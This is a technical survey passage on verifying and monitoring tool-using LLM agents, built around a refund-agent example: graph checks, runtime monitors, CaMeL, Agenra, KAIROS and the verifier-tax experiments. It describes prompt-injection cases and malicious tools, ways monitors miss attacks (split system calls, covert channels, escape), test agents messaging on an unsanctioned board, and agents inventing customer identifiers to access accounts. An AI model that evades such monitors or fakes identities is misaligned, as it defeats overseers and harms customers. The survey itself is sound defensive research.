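Let *φ* describe the permitted starting conditions, *ψ* the safety property, and *α* one control cycle in the model. An engineer first proves that if *φ* is true at the start, *ψ* is true after any number of repetitions of *α*. ModelPlex then derives a formula *χ*(*x*, *x*⁺) from *α*. This formula is true only if the model permits a move from the measured state *x* to the next measured state *x*⁺. Stated informally, the theorem is:

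> If the system starts in a state that satisfies *φ*, and every two successive measurements satisfy *χ*, then *ψ* is true at every measurement.

If every measured step is possible in the model, the measured sequence is a run of the model, and the original proof covers all such runs.

Mitsch and Platzer explain the method with a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres, now contains 70, and has a controller that sets the inflow every 10 seconds. The inflow must not exceed (100 − 70) / 10, or 3 litres per second. The controller sets it to 2 litres per second, so the model predicts 90 litres after 10 seconds. If the sensor shows 95, the tank has not overflowed, but something the model does not include is affecting it, perhaps a second open inlet. The monitor raises an alarm while the tank still has room for 5 litres.

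ModelPlex can also check the controller's choice before the valve moves and replace a bad choice with a safe fallback. It cannot check the physical result in advance, because the water is already flowing by the time there is a result to check.

For the refund agent, the verified model is the workflow graph, and *χ* can test whether the agent's last two nodes form an edge in *E*. If every path through the graph satisfies the norm, then so does any run that starts at the entry and whose observed steps are all edges. The monitor only needs a stored copy of the graph that passed the check. If a developer adds an edge from "router" to "refund" to the running system without checking the graph again, the first run that tries to use that edge fails the test. Software can hold a step until a monitor has checked it, so the monitor can stop the run before the refund node executes.

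Praetor, the firewall built from records of harmless runs, also compares steps with a stored automaton, but a match there shows only that the step is consistent with past runs. The proof for the verified graph also covers any step that matches the graph.

The test can only catch errors that the graph is detailed enough to show. If a refund follows a refused approval, every step is still an edge in *E*, so the test misses the error. To catch it, the developer has to add the condition to the model, so that the step from "human approval" to "refund" is permitted only if approval was granted.

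This kind of monitor works well with the previous method. The shop can use the graph to decide where to skip the alignment judge, and a lookup that takes little compute then checks at every step that the agent is still following that graph.

### Verifying each plan as the agent writes it

An agent that plans as it goes has no graph for developers to check before deployment. But if the model must write a complete plan for each request before acting, a program can check that plan.

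Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It splits an agent's work between two models. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. A "quarantined" model extracts values from untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy.

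In their example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the meeting notes contain his address and the document's name. An attacker who edits the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads them, but could still replace Bob's address. The policy therefore has to check whether the recipient may read the document. If not, the agent can ask the user.

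CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It fixes the plan early but does most of its checking during the run, so it does not quite fit the description "verify the plan, then run it".

ACE, by Evan Li, Tushin Mallick and colleagues (2025), has a separate static step. It is designed for assistants that use apps from several suppliers, any of which could be malicious. The name stands for "abstract, concrete, execute":

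- A model first writes an abstract plan from trusted information only, so an app's description cannot influence which steps the plan contains.
- The system then matches each step to an installed app, which produces a concrete plan.
- Static analysis checks whether this plan could break the user's limits on the flow of information, such as "nothing from my bank may reach the messaging app".
- During execution, barriers between the apps enforce the plan and keep their data apart.

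If the refund agent worked this way, a question about a parcel might produce a three-step plan: look up the order, extract the delivery status, and reply. The plan contains no refund call, so an instruction hidden on the courier's tracking page could not cause a refund. However, the planning model might misread the question as a complaint and include a refund from the start. If the plan also put an approval before the refund, an order rule would accept it. Fixing the plan early is a good defence against instructions from outsiders but a weak one against misunderstandings by the planning model.

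The result also covers only one request, so the system has to repeat the check for each new plan. A model that must plan before it reads the data may leave out a step it later needs. For example, the agent may not know that the shop sent the order in two parcels until it looks up the order.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that applies the same idea at a lower level. Before it starts, an agent must declare which files, network addresses, tools and outputs it needs, and which actions require a person's confirmation. The system then creates only the declared interfaces. An agent that did not declare network access has no function for making a network request, so a monitor has no such call to block. While the agent runs, another layer compares each outside effect with the declaration. The design assumes that declarations come from a trusted source,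 which leaves open who would notice if a declaration listed more than the agent needs.

### Proving each change of permissions

Agents that run for hours or days often need access that nobody foresaw. A person who has to approve every request may soon stop reading them. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes work at NVIDIA that uses the constraint solver Z3 to check changes to agents' access. This work builds on an earlier project at AWS, which used proofs to check customers' access policies.

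The central question is whether a new policy stays within a fixed boundary. Let *P*(*r*) be true if the new policy permits the request *r*, and *B*(*r*) if the boundary allows it. The solver looks for a request that satisfies

```
P(r) and not B(r)
```

If the policy permits no request that the boundary forbids, the policy is within the boundary. Otherwise, the solver returns such a request as a concrete example. Suppose the refund agent asks for access to the courier's website to look up parcels, and the shop's boundary allows only reading there. A careless policy might permit every kind of request to the site. The solver could then return a request that redirects a parcel to another delivery address, which is much easier for an employee to understand than the text of the policy.

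OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in isolated environments, pairs this proof with a runtime check. A supervisor outside the agent's environment checks outgoing requests against the policy and can allow a read while blocking a write to the same service. According to NVIDIA, it also keeps the real passwords and keys away from the agent and inserts them only after a request has passed. The proof covers what the policy would permit, and the supervisor enforces the policy. Neither can show whether a permitted request serves the user.

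NVIDIA tested a version in which a language model reviews proposed changes instead of a person. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, other agents tried to get write access to a protected code repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. The reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal, which included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect.

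This supports putting an exact check behind a fallible reviewer, but it is a single case. The proposal was also malformed, so a simple format check might have rejected it without any proof.

### Revising the workflow after a failed run

Information can also pass from runs back to the workflow. *Lean4Agent* (June 2026) describes a library with three layers of checks, written in the proof language Lean 4, and a program called LeanEvolve that uses the results to repair workflows.

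The lowest layer checks the structure, for example whether a step reads a variable that no earlier step has written. In the middle layer, a language model derives each step's preconditions and postconditions from the step's instructions. This layer then checks that the postconditions of earlier steps satisfy the preconditions of later ones, assuming that each step can meet its postconditions.

The model may still fail to meet a postcondition in a particular run, so the top layer searches the record of that run for the step where the postcondition was false. It checks exact conditions with Lean, some others (such as whether a web address works) with Python programs, and conditions that exist only in English with a language model.

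When a workflow has passed the middle layer but a run gives a wrong or doubtful answer, LeanEvolve passes the failing step and the violated condition to a language model, which rewrites that part of the workflow. Suppose the refund agent pays $400 after an approval for $40. The top layer would find that the postcondition "the amount paid equals the amount approved" was false at "refund". A good revision would make the refund tool read the approved amount from the application's state, so that the model no longer writes it, rather than just tell the model to be careful.

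The tests used 50 hard programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers, with five language models. Workflows that passed verification did better than workflows that failed it, by 14.80% on the programming problems and 9.07% on the questions. This does not show that verification caused the difference, because a language model wrote the candidate workflows, and those with inconsistent conditions may well have been worse in other ways.

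LeanEvolve added another 7.47% on the programming problems. However, it reran each revised workflow on the problem that had just failed, and it could use error messages from that problem's tests. A second attempt with error messages can succeed even if the workflow is no better in general. The result therefore shows that revision can help solve a task that had failed, but it is weaker evidence that the revised workflow will do better on new tasks.

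Only new tasks matter to the shop, since the 400 dollars are already gone. Revising the workflow can also introduce new faults. For example, a language model that tries to fix slow refunds might add the edge from "router" to "refund". The shop should therefore run the graph check again before it uses the revised version.

### The refund agent with all three checks

Suppose the shop now uses the graph check, the amount rule and an alignment judge together. It adds a node called "alignment check" between "look up order" and "human approval":

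```
look up order    →  alignment check, or reply
alignment check  →  human approval, or reply
human approval   →  refund, or reply
```

When the model proposes a refund, the judge compares the proposal with the customer's message. If the proposal doesn't fit the message, the agent asks the customer what they want and doesn't send the proposal to an employee. If an employee approves the refund, the amount rule compares the refund call with the approval before any money moves.

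The three faults then meet these checks:

| Fault | Graph check | Alignment judge | Amount rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge from "router" to "refund" | Finds it before deployment | Never runs, because the edge skips it | Blocks the refund, because no approved amount exists |
| 400 dollars after an approval for 40 | Cannot detect it | Has already accepted the proposal for 40 | Blocks the call |
| Unrequested refund for a late parcel | Cannot detect it | Probably stops it | Permits it |

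The graph check shows the developer the faulty path before the first customer writes in. The amount rule would block unapproved refunds even without the graph check, but only once customers started to use the new path. The agent would attempt a refund for each small claim, the rule would block it, and none of these customers would get any money until a developer found the cause.

The extra edge also skips the judge, and the amount rule does not make up for that. If the shop's records still contain an approval for the same order and amount from an earlier conversation, the rule permits the refund, and nothing compares the refund with the customer's new message. The developer can prevent this by rerunning the test for human-free paths with "alignment check" in place of the human node. The static check can then establish that a runtime check is on every path where the shop needs it.

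The static result also reduces what the monitors have to do. No path leads from "reply" to "refund", so once a run reaches "reply", the shop can switch off both refund checks. No path visits "refund" twice either, so the monitor doesn't have to count refunds within a run, as long as each visit makes only one call. It still needs a record of refunds across runs, because a customer can write again about the same order.

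The largest saving comes from having the judge review fewer runs. Suppose 200 of the shop's 1,000 daily runs propose a refund, and all 10 misaligned runs are among them. At ProvenanceGuard's error rates, reviewing only those 200 would reduce the correct runs interrupted from about 144 to about 28, and roughly one alarm in four would be real instead of one in 16. The shop could limit the judge this way without checking the graph, but it would then rely on the developer's belief that no other path leads to a refund.

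The order check is harder to drop, because the graph search cannot show that the employee agreed. The amount rule can cover this if the shop's records return an approved amount only when the employee has agreed. The shop then needs no separate monitor for order, but a mistake in those records would disable both protections.

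## What the combined guarantee assumes

With the graph check and the amount rule both in place, the strongest conclusion the shop can defend is that no run of this agent violates the norm *N*: every refund follows an approval for the same order and the same amount. This includes runs that no test has tried, but it depends on six premises:

| Premise | Graph check needs it | Monitor needs it |
|---|---|---|
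| The extracted graph matches the program | Yes | No |
| The specification captures the norm | Yes | Yes |
| Every action with an effect passes the checker | No | Yes |
| Event labels match real effects | Yes | Yes |
| The monitor is correct and acts before the effect | No | Yes |
| The workflow has not changed since its verification | Yes | No |

Both checks cover the order of steps. As long as each covers it in full, that part of *N* holds if all the premises in either column are true. Once the shop uses the graph result to switch off a runtime check, for example after a run has reached "reply", that part of *N* depends on all six premises being true.

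The conclusion about the graph follows from the exhaustive search. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* gives a short proof for the monitor. Let *u* be the sequence of effects that have already happened, *x* the next proposed effect, and *L* the set of sequences that satisfy the norm. The monitor releases *x* only if *ux*, the sequence *u* followed by *x*, is in *L*. At the start *u* is empty, and the empty sequence is in *L*. Blocking *x* leaves *u* unchanged, and releasing *x* extends *u* to *ux*, which is also in *L*, so *u* always stays in *L*. The proof works only for safety properties, so it covers refunds but not the duty to reply.

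### The extracted graph matches the program

Xavier and colleagues call an extraction correct if every node corresponds to a step in the program, every step has a node, and an edge joins two nodes exactly when the program permits that transition. An extra edge can cause a false alarm, while a missing edge can hide a violation.

The definition also omits node types, so an extractor can satisfy it and still classify the model step "humanize reply" as a human step.

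*Agentproof*'s extractors have passed tests only on stand-ins for real framework objects. A second extractor that works from the source code would give better evidence, because an edge would then stay hidden only if both extractors missed it. Xavier and colleagues have written one but have not yet compared the two. During a run, the shop can also compare each step with the stored graph, as in ModelPlex, and stop at any edge the graph lacks.

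### The specification captures the norm

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send the public parts of a private report to a colleague, Alice, once. The original policy required the text to be labelled "public", the address to come from the company directory, and the agent to send only one message. It let the agent send Alice unrelated public text, because no rule tied the text to the report. A new rule required the text to come from the step that removes private fields. The agent could still put an attacker's text through that step, so the policy also needed a rule about where the step's input came from.

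Much of Agenra has a proof in the language Lean, but the proof relates the monitor to the policy, and a monitor can follow an incomplete policy perfectly. Shivakumar and colleagues say that their monitor cannot enforce a missing rule, and suggest that an independent test of the outcome may reveal the gap. The shop could compare a sample of payments with what employees remember approving, although it would find the missing rule only after losing some money.

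### Every action with an effect passes the checker

This premise is called complete mediation. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) stresses that the check must happen at every attempt, so it would not be enough to clear the agent once each morning to use the refund tool.

The premise fails if the agent has a way to act that the monitor doesn't cover. Suppose the shop adds a tool for running short scripts, so that the agent can add up the prices in an order. The amount rule applies only to the refund tool, but a script could send a request straight to the payment company. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *KAIROS* that a monitor attached to an agent's tools covers only the actions that go through those tools. Complete mediation is therefore an assumption about how the system was set up.

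Keeping the payment password away from the script tool may well be enough for an agent with a few narrow tools. This is harder for coding agents, whose job is to write and run scripts with the user's access. Hempel and colleagues therefore place the monitor outside the agent. They run the agent in a small virtual machine that connects to the outside only through files, the network and a channel to the user, so a script's requests go through the same monitor as tool calls. Every effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside the virtual machine. The monitoring adds about two milliseconds per operation.

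Those guarantees assume that the virtual machine has no other exits and that the host computer and the monitor work correctly. They also assume that the company supplying the language model does not collude with an attacker, because the agent's traffic with the model counts as internal. Hempel and colleagues also exclude escapes from the virtual machine and covert channels, in which a program hides a message in something that looks harmless. Agents sometimes find channels that nobody intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how test agents at OpenAI exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board in July 2026.

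### Work handed to another agent

Complete mediation also fails when the effect happens on somebody else's computer. Suppose the shop's agent asks the payment company's agent to "refund order 1182, 40 dollars", and a minute later receives the update "refunded 400 dollars". The shop's monitor detects the violation immediately, but the customer already has the money.

Agents from different companies can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes it as a protocol for "potentially opaque" agents, which work together without access to each other's internal state. The monitoring software in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* can hold an outgoing A2A message until its monitors have reached a verdict, but it can only record the status updates and results that come back.

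The shop could try to cancel the task, but the other agent may not support cancelling. If it does, the caller should expect no more updates about the task, according to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the cancel command. Cancelling does not help with a payment that has already gone out.

Checking the shop's outgoing messages can establish that the shop never *requests* an unapproved refund, but not that the remote agent never pays one. To guarantee that no unapproved refund is paid, the shop has to make the payment itself. The remote agent can assess the claim and propose a refund, which the shop's refund tool pays only if the shop's monitor allows it. Where that is impractical, the payment company could enforce a spending limit equal to the approved amount, but the guarantee would then depend on the payment company's software.

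### Event labels match real effects

A coding agent might run the shell command `pytest`, which starts a project's tests. A monitor that labels commands by name would record this as "run tests". If an attacker had altered one of the tests to delete a system file, the label would still be accurate, but it would omit the deletion.

In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) built attacks of this kind and others that hide the harmful effect inside a tool. One of their tools, `validate_patch`, checks a proposed code change as advertised but also deletes a file that holds group passwords. None of AgentSpec's rules matched the call, so the deletion went ahead, although the same rules blocked seven harmless calls in that run. Two defences that examined only prompts and tool calls also allowed the call, because nothing in those records looked wrong.

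The graph check has the same weakness because it assumes that the "look up order" tool only looks up orders. It would pass a graph even if that tool also issued store credit.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool carry labels that describe its behaviour, such as "read-only" and "destructive". Under the standard, all these labels are hints that may not describe the tool's behaviour faithfully, and software should distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. The premise is reasonable for the shop's refund tool, because the shop wrote it and can read the code, but it is much weaker for a tool downloaded from a marketplace.

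A monitor can avoid relying on names by checking system calls, as Tether does. Joos and Pradel's monitor holds each system call before the operating system carries it out, so it can refuse a deletion while the rest of the tool runs normally. But coding tasks can involve many kinds of legitimate file operations, and no fixed list of rules separates them cleanly from attacks. A language model therefore judges the calls that simple rules don't settle. Of 340 attacks, 99.41% succeeded without the monitor and 10.59% with it. Checking system calls made the labels more reliable, but some labels now depend on the model's judgement instead of an exact rule.

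### The monitor is correct and acts before the effect

A monitor can correctly identify a harmful action too late to stop it. In the test with `validate_patch`, a monitor called AgentSentinel flagged the deletion and killed the process, but the file had already been deleted. Joos and Pradel note that an attacker could split a larger attack into steps that each finish within one system call, so that every step takes effect before the monitor reacts.

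Timing can also cause errors when every check runs before the action it checks. Suppose an employee approves one 40-dollar refund for order 1182, but the customer writes twice and two runs of the agent each propose the refund. Both monitors look up the approval at the same moment, find it unused, and release the payment. Each verdict was correct for the records at that moment, but the customer receives 80 dollars. The proof in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* rules this out by assuming that checks and effects happen one at a time, so that the monitor compares each call with what has actually happened.

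Agenra uses up the permission before the tool runs, so in the shop, the second refund would be blocked. But a failed attempt uses up the permission too, because the monitor may be unable to detect whether the payment went through. If the payment service times out, the agent cannot try again until somebody grants a new permission. For payments, this delay is probably better than the risk of paying twice.

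Agenra has a correctness proof for the core of its monitor, the code that decides each call. The proof doesn't cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core, or the Lean compiler. The agent and monitor also run in one process, separated by an ordinary Python mechanism that cannot confine arbitrary Python code. An agent that could run its own code in that process might bypass the core without finding any error in it. The proof still leaves reviewers less to check, because they can concentrate on the parts it doesn't cover.

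The monitor must act before the effect, but it can sometimes delay its decision until then. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a coding agent follows a web guide's instructions to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. The monitor cannot tell whether the hook is useful or malicious, so it holds the change in a temporary copy of the files and lets the agent continue. When the hook runs, it tries to send out a private key, and the monitor blocks the request and discards the hook.

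The shop could similarly hold a refund until the end of the run, when more evidence is available. This works only if the agent doesn't need to know before then whether the refund succeeded. Otherwise, the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way, and the payment may then fail.

### The workflow has not changed since its verification

Some frameworks let software add agents or change the permitted transitions during a run. Suppose the shop decides to ask for approval earlier and replaces the graph while the agent is working:

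```
old:  router  →  look up order   →  human approval  →  refund
new:  router  →  human approval  →  look up order   →  refund
```

Both versions of the graph pass the joint search. But a run that is at "look up order" when the change takes effect has no approval yet, and its next step in the new graph is "refund", so it issues the refund without approval.

Verifying every new graph before it takes effect takes little computation, but the example shows that searching only from the entry node isn't enough. The program must also start from every pair of node and automaton state that an unfinished run currently occupies. In the example, it would start from (look up order, Waiting) and find the violation in one step. A simpler policy is to let unfinished runs finish on the old graph.

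A live monitor would catch this fault without any new search, which is why Xavier and colleagues list runtime checks as a defence against changed graphs. This defence works only if the new parts are connected to the monitor. If the change adds an agent with its own refund tool, and nobody has put the monitor in front of that tool, both the workflow verification and the runtime check will miss the fault.

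Specifications also change, and a change that only adds authority can block a legitimate action and allow a forbidden one. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example about deleting files that also applies to refunds. Suppose the agent may refund orders 1183 and 1182 once each, and the software checks the permission for 1183 first. Somebody then widens that permission to cover either order. A refund for 1182 now uses up the widened permission, so a later refund for 1183 fails. The agent can also refund 1182 twice, once under each permission.

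Shivakumar and colleagues developed a check for revisions like this. They tested it on 51 revisions they wrote themselves, and it certified all 21 that kept every legitimate sequence of calls working and none of the 30 that broke one. The check certifies only that old sequences still work, so a revised policy needs a separate check for safety. In the report example, a revision that doubled the number of permitted messages passed, even though it let the agent send the report twice.

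Few papers focus on how long a verification result stays valid. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped, only 14 were mainly about validity over time, the fewest in any of their five categories.

### Why an alignment check adds only an error rate

If all six premises are true, the amount rule never releases a wrong amount. If a wrong amount does get through, an engineer can look for which premise was false. But the alignment judge can accept an unrequested refund even if every premise about the software around it is true.

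A better model would make fewer mistakes but could not avoid them all. For example, two customers may send the same complaint about a third late parcel, one wanting money and the other an apology, and no judge can be right about both without asking them.

Hempel and colleagues prove that no effect leaves the virtual machine unless the monitor releases it, but they only measure whether the monitor releases the right effects. On AgentDojo, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.0% to 2.7%. Their system uses a language model to decide the effects that the written policy leaves open, and in this test the model mainly helped by letting legitimate work through. When they refused all of those effects instead, attacks succeeded about as often, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks, compared with 85.1% with the model.

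An error rate also applies only to cases like those in the test. It can rise when customers write differently, when the provider changes the model, or when an attacker addresses the judge in text it has to read. Hempel and colleagues limit the damage by letting the model decide only what the policy leaves open, so it can never release anything the policy forbids.

The shop can still guarantee that no refund goes out unless the judge has accepted it. This is a norm about order, and the graph check and the monitor can establish it under the same six premises. They cannot establish that the judge was right. If the judge misses 5% of unrequested refunds, the shop will pay 5 out of every 100 unrequested refunds that the agent proposes and an employee approves, even though every part of the system is working as designed.

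### Errors that the layers share

If the checks' mistakes are independent, the shop can reduce missed violations as far as it likes by adding checks. For example, if two checks each miss 10% of violations, both will miss 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose both rely on the same specification, and the specification wrongly permits 5% of the violations. Both checks miss all of those. They also miss 1% of the remaining 95%, so together they miss

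```
0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595
```

or about 6%, which is six times the figure for independent checks. More checks of the same kind hardly help:

| Checks (each misses 10%) | Violations the specification permits | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 1.0% |
| Two | 5% | about 6.0% |
| Three | 5% | about 5.1% |
| Two | 1% | about 2.0% |

Adding checks cannot reduce the figure below the 5% that the specification permits, so the shop gains far more by correcting the specification than by adding a third check. Translations from English into a formal language have often gone wrong, so the true figure may be higher than 5%.

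Checks can share data and models as well as a specification. If an employee approves a refund of 40 dollars but the shop's database stores 400, the amount rule and any other check that uses the database will compare the refund with 400. Two judges built on the same language model may both misread the same customer.

Having different people write the two specifications helps with slips, such as reversing the order of two steps. It helps less when the English sentence they work from is unclear. Two people who read "no refund before approval" may both let one approval cover two refunds, because neither thought about that case.

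### Whether one check is enough

The case for using only a monitor is strong. If the monitor surrounds the whole agent, no refund can leave without passing its check. The proof by induction then covers every run, regardless of the path it takes or the model the shop uses. Neither a faulty graph nor a change to the graph during a run can cause a violation. The graph check depends on an extractor that may be wrong, and it has no access to amounts, so it seems to add work without adding safety.

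This is largely correct for norm *N*. If the monitor's premises are true, removing the graph check would not let any wrong refunds through. But the shop also wants its agent to work, and with the extra edge from "router" to "refund", the monitor would keep blocking small claims.

Dead ends are worse because a monitor has no action to block. In an example from Xavier and colleagues, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails and forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Replies to urgent emails still go out, while replies to ordinary ones remain drafts and no error appears. If the shop's "refund" node lost its edge to "reply", customers would get their money but no reply. A monitor could raise an alarm or send a standard reply, but it cannot restore the missing edge, which the graph check finds before any customer writes in.

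Conversely, a strict enough workflow graph makes a runtime monitor unnecessary. Suppose a shop's refund tool reads the approved amount from the application's state instead of taking it from the model. The only edge into "refund" is the one the program follows when an employee says yes, and the agent has no tool that can run scripts. The model then cannot set the refund to 400 dollars or skip the approval. The shop can verify all this in advance, and it has no separate monitor that could crash or delay a payment.

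This is good design, and for an agent as narrow as the shop's it removes much of the need for a monitor. However, some of the checking still happens during each refund, because the code that reads the approved amount and the code that tests for a "yes" now do what the amount rule did. Reading the graph doesn't show that this code is correct, so an independent monitor is still useful if, for example, a developer swaps the two outcomes of the approval.

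The agent also has to keep running the same tight graph. In the example of the replaced workflow, both versions were tight, but the unapproved payment happened during the change from one to the other. The unrequested refund for a late parcel also follows a path that the shop has verified, so to catch it the shop has to compare the proposal with the customer's message, which does not exist until the agent is running.

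## Safe actions and safely completed tasks in experiments

A monitor can block every wrong refund while customers still don't receive the correct ones. The share of unsafe actions blocked doesn't measure this failure, so some researchers also report the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without violating any norm.

For *n* tasks, let *r*ᵢ be 1 if the agent completes task *i* correctly and 0 if not. Let *v*ᵢ be 1 if that run contains at least one violation and 0 if not. Then

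```
success rate       = sum of r_i / n
safe success rate  = sum of r_i × (1 − v_i) / n
```

The difference between the two rates is the share of tasks that the agent completes while breaking a norm.

Suppose 100 customers ask the shop for refunds, and the monitor checks only the amount:

| Runs | What the agent does | Completed | Safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Pays the approved amount | Yes | Yes |
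| 10 | Tries a wrong amount, then corrects it after the monitor blocks the call | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | Tries a wrong amount, then gives up after the monitor blocks the call | No | No |
| 10 | Pays the approved amount, but finds the order by inventing a customer number | Yes | No |

The monitor blocks all 30 wrong amounts, so it scores 100%. The success rate is 80% and the safe success rate is 70%. Twenty tasks fail because the agent gives up, and ten count as unsafe because they violate a norm that the monitor doesn't check.

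A monitor that misses a few attempts can also let many runs go wrong. If it blocks each unsafe attempt with probability 0.94, and its verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

```
1 − 0.94^10 ≈ 0.46
```

Treating repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption. An exact rule always gives the same verdict on the same call, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a blocked refund. A language model may also repeat its verdict on similar calls. If it always does, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through stays at 6%, but in those 6% of runs all ten get through.

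### The verifier tax

The 94% figure comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Kamath and colleagues used to test Agent-C. Each model attempted every airline and retail task three times in each of three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 runs.

In the simplest set-up, the model's tool calls go straight to the tools. In the other two, a planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the call, and a verifier accepts or rejects it. The same language model is used for all three roles. In one of these set-ups the verifier has only general instructions, and in the other it also has the company's rules. After a rejection, the actor receives the reason and tries again. If the verifier rejects three proposals in a row, the software lets the third through.

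Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals from GPT-OSS-20B in the retail tasks. Yet the safe success rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and set-up, and 5.3% in the other. They call the overhead of checking, which does not guarantee safe completion, the "verifier tax".

The phrase suggests that checking made things worse, but the results without a verifier were just as poor:

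| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Safely completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier with rules | Safely completed, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The safe success rate rose slightly in three rows and stayed at zero in the other, although most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Adding a verifier clearly increased computation, with the agents using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

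### Invented identifiers

In most of the retail violations, the agent invented identifiers. In one task, a customer wants to change a delivery address but hesitates to share personal details. The agent searches for a customer called "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, gets access to an account, and completes the task. The run passes the benchmark because the final database is correct, but Sah and colleagues count it as unsafe because the agent never established who the customer was. They found violations of this kind in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

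With the rules in the verifier's prompt, about 97% of GPT-OSS-20B's successful retail runs still contained a violation. This is hard to reconcile with a verifier that stops 94% of unsafe proposals. If it missed the other 6% by chance, runs would need more than 50 unsafe attempts each to reach 97%, but the average run made only about 26 model calls, including the planner's and the verifier's.

More likely, the verifier and the later audit applied different norms. Under the verifier's prompt, which the paper prints in an appendix, tools that search for customer data "MUST be APPROVED". This is sensible because an agent has to search for a customer before it can confirm who they are. But the agent entered the invented name and postcode in a search, so the verifier could follow its instructions and still approve the most common violation.

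This is a fault in the specification, and an exact check could correct much of it. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier without a source earlier in the session, but they have not tested it. For the shop, the program would have to accept order numbers that the customer typed as well as those that a tool returned.

The paper also attributes the low safe success rate to agents that cannot recover after a rejection, but its figures only weakly support this. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs without rejections or tool errors. The models failed most tasks whether or not the verifier intervened. Letting the last proposal through after three rejections also had little effect, since only 28 runs reached that limit and one of them succeeded.

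Two other problems make the exact numbers less reliable. A script labelled the violations, and the check on its labels used GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test. In a separate series of retail runs with the same 15-turn limit, GPT-OSS-20B completed only 3.2% of the tasks, compared with roughly 21% in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues point to random variation in the simulated customers, but such variation seems too small to explain a sevenfold difference.

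### Why Agent-C's results look so different

Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so their completion figures are safe success rates. On the same retail tasks, GPT-5's rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6% with Agent-C. Both experiments checked calls before execution and let the agent try again after a call was refused, yet rates were above 70% in one and near zero in the other.

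GPT-5 is a much stronger model, but that is only part of the explanation. With Agent-C, Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the retail tasks, although it has fewer parameters than either model in *The Verifier Tax*.

The definition of a violation probably matters more. Agent-C's perfect compliance is measured against the rules it enforces. The audit by Sah and colleagues also counted invented identifiers in searches as violations, although their verifier had instructions to allow them. Under the same audit, Agent-C's safe success rate might fall, unless its rules already cover where identifiers come from.

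The experiments also use different checkers. Agent-C uses a constraint solver that applies the rules exactly and blocks forbidden calls even when the model has run out of attempts. The verifier in the other experiment is the same small model that proposed the call, so it may repeat the same mistake.

Dantas and colleagues say Agent-C raises completion because it produces a compliant alternative, whereas other systems only block. This doesn't cleanly distinguish Agent-C's experiment from the one in *The Verifier Tax*, where the actor also receives a reason and may revise its call. In some systems, the response to a violation does affect completion. Asking for a new plan helped VeriGuard complete more tasks, while ProbGuard's warnings lowered completion.

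To find out how much each difference contributes, researchers would have to run both checkers with the same models and audit all the runs the same way.

### Replaying recorded attacks

An experiment can also test a monitor without running an agent. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* feeds recorded runs from existing benchmarks to MonPoly, a monitor for temporal rules that can refer to data and elapsed time. Different rules can then be tested on exactly the same behaviour. This method cannot measure the safe success rate, because a recorded agent never reacts to being blocked.

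The main test uses five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. The recordings come from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one.

| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule raised an alarm |
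|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Attacks in STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

The precision of these alarms depends on how common attacks are. In the AgentDojo recordings, about 58% of alarms concerned a successful attack, but nearly every run in that collection included an attempted attack. If only 1 run in 100 were a successful attack and the rest were harmless, about 1 alarm in 42 would be real at the same detection and false-alarm rates. The paper recommends these general rules for selecting runs for human review, not for blocking calls.

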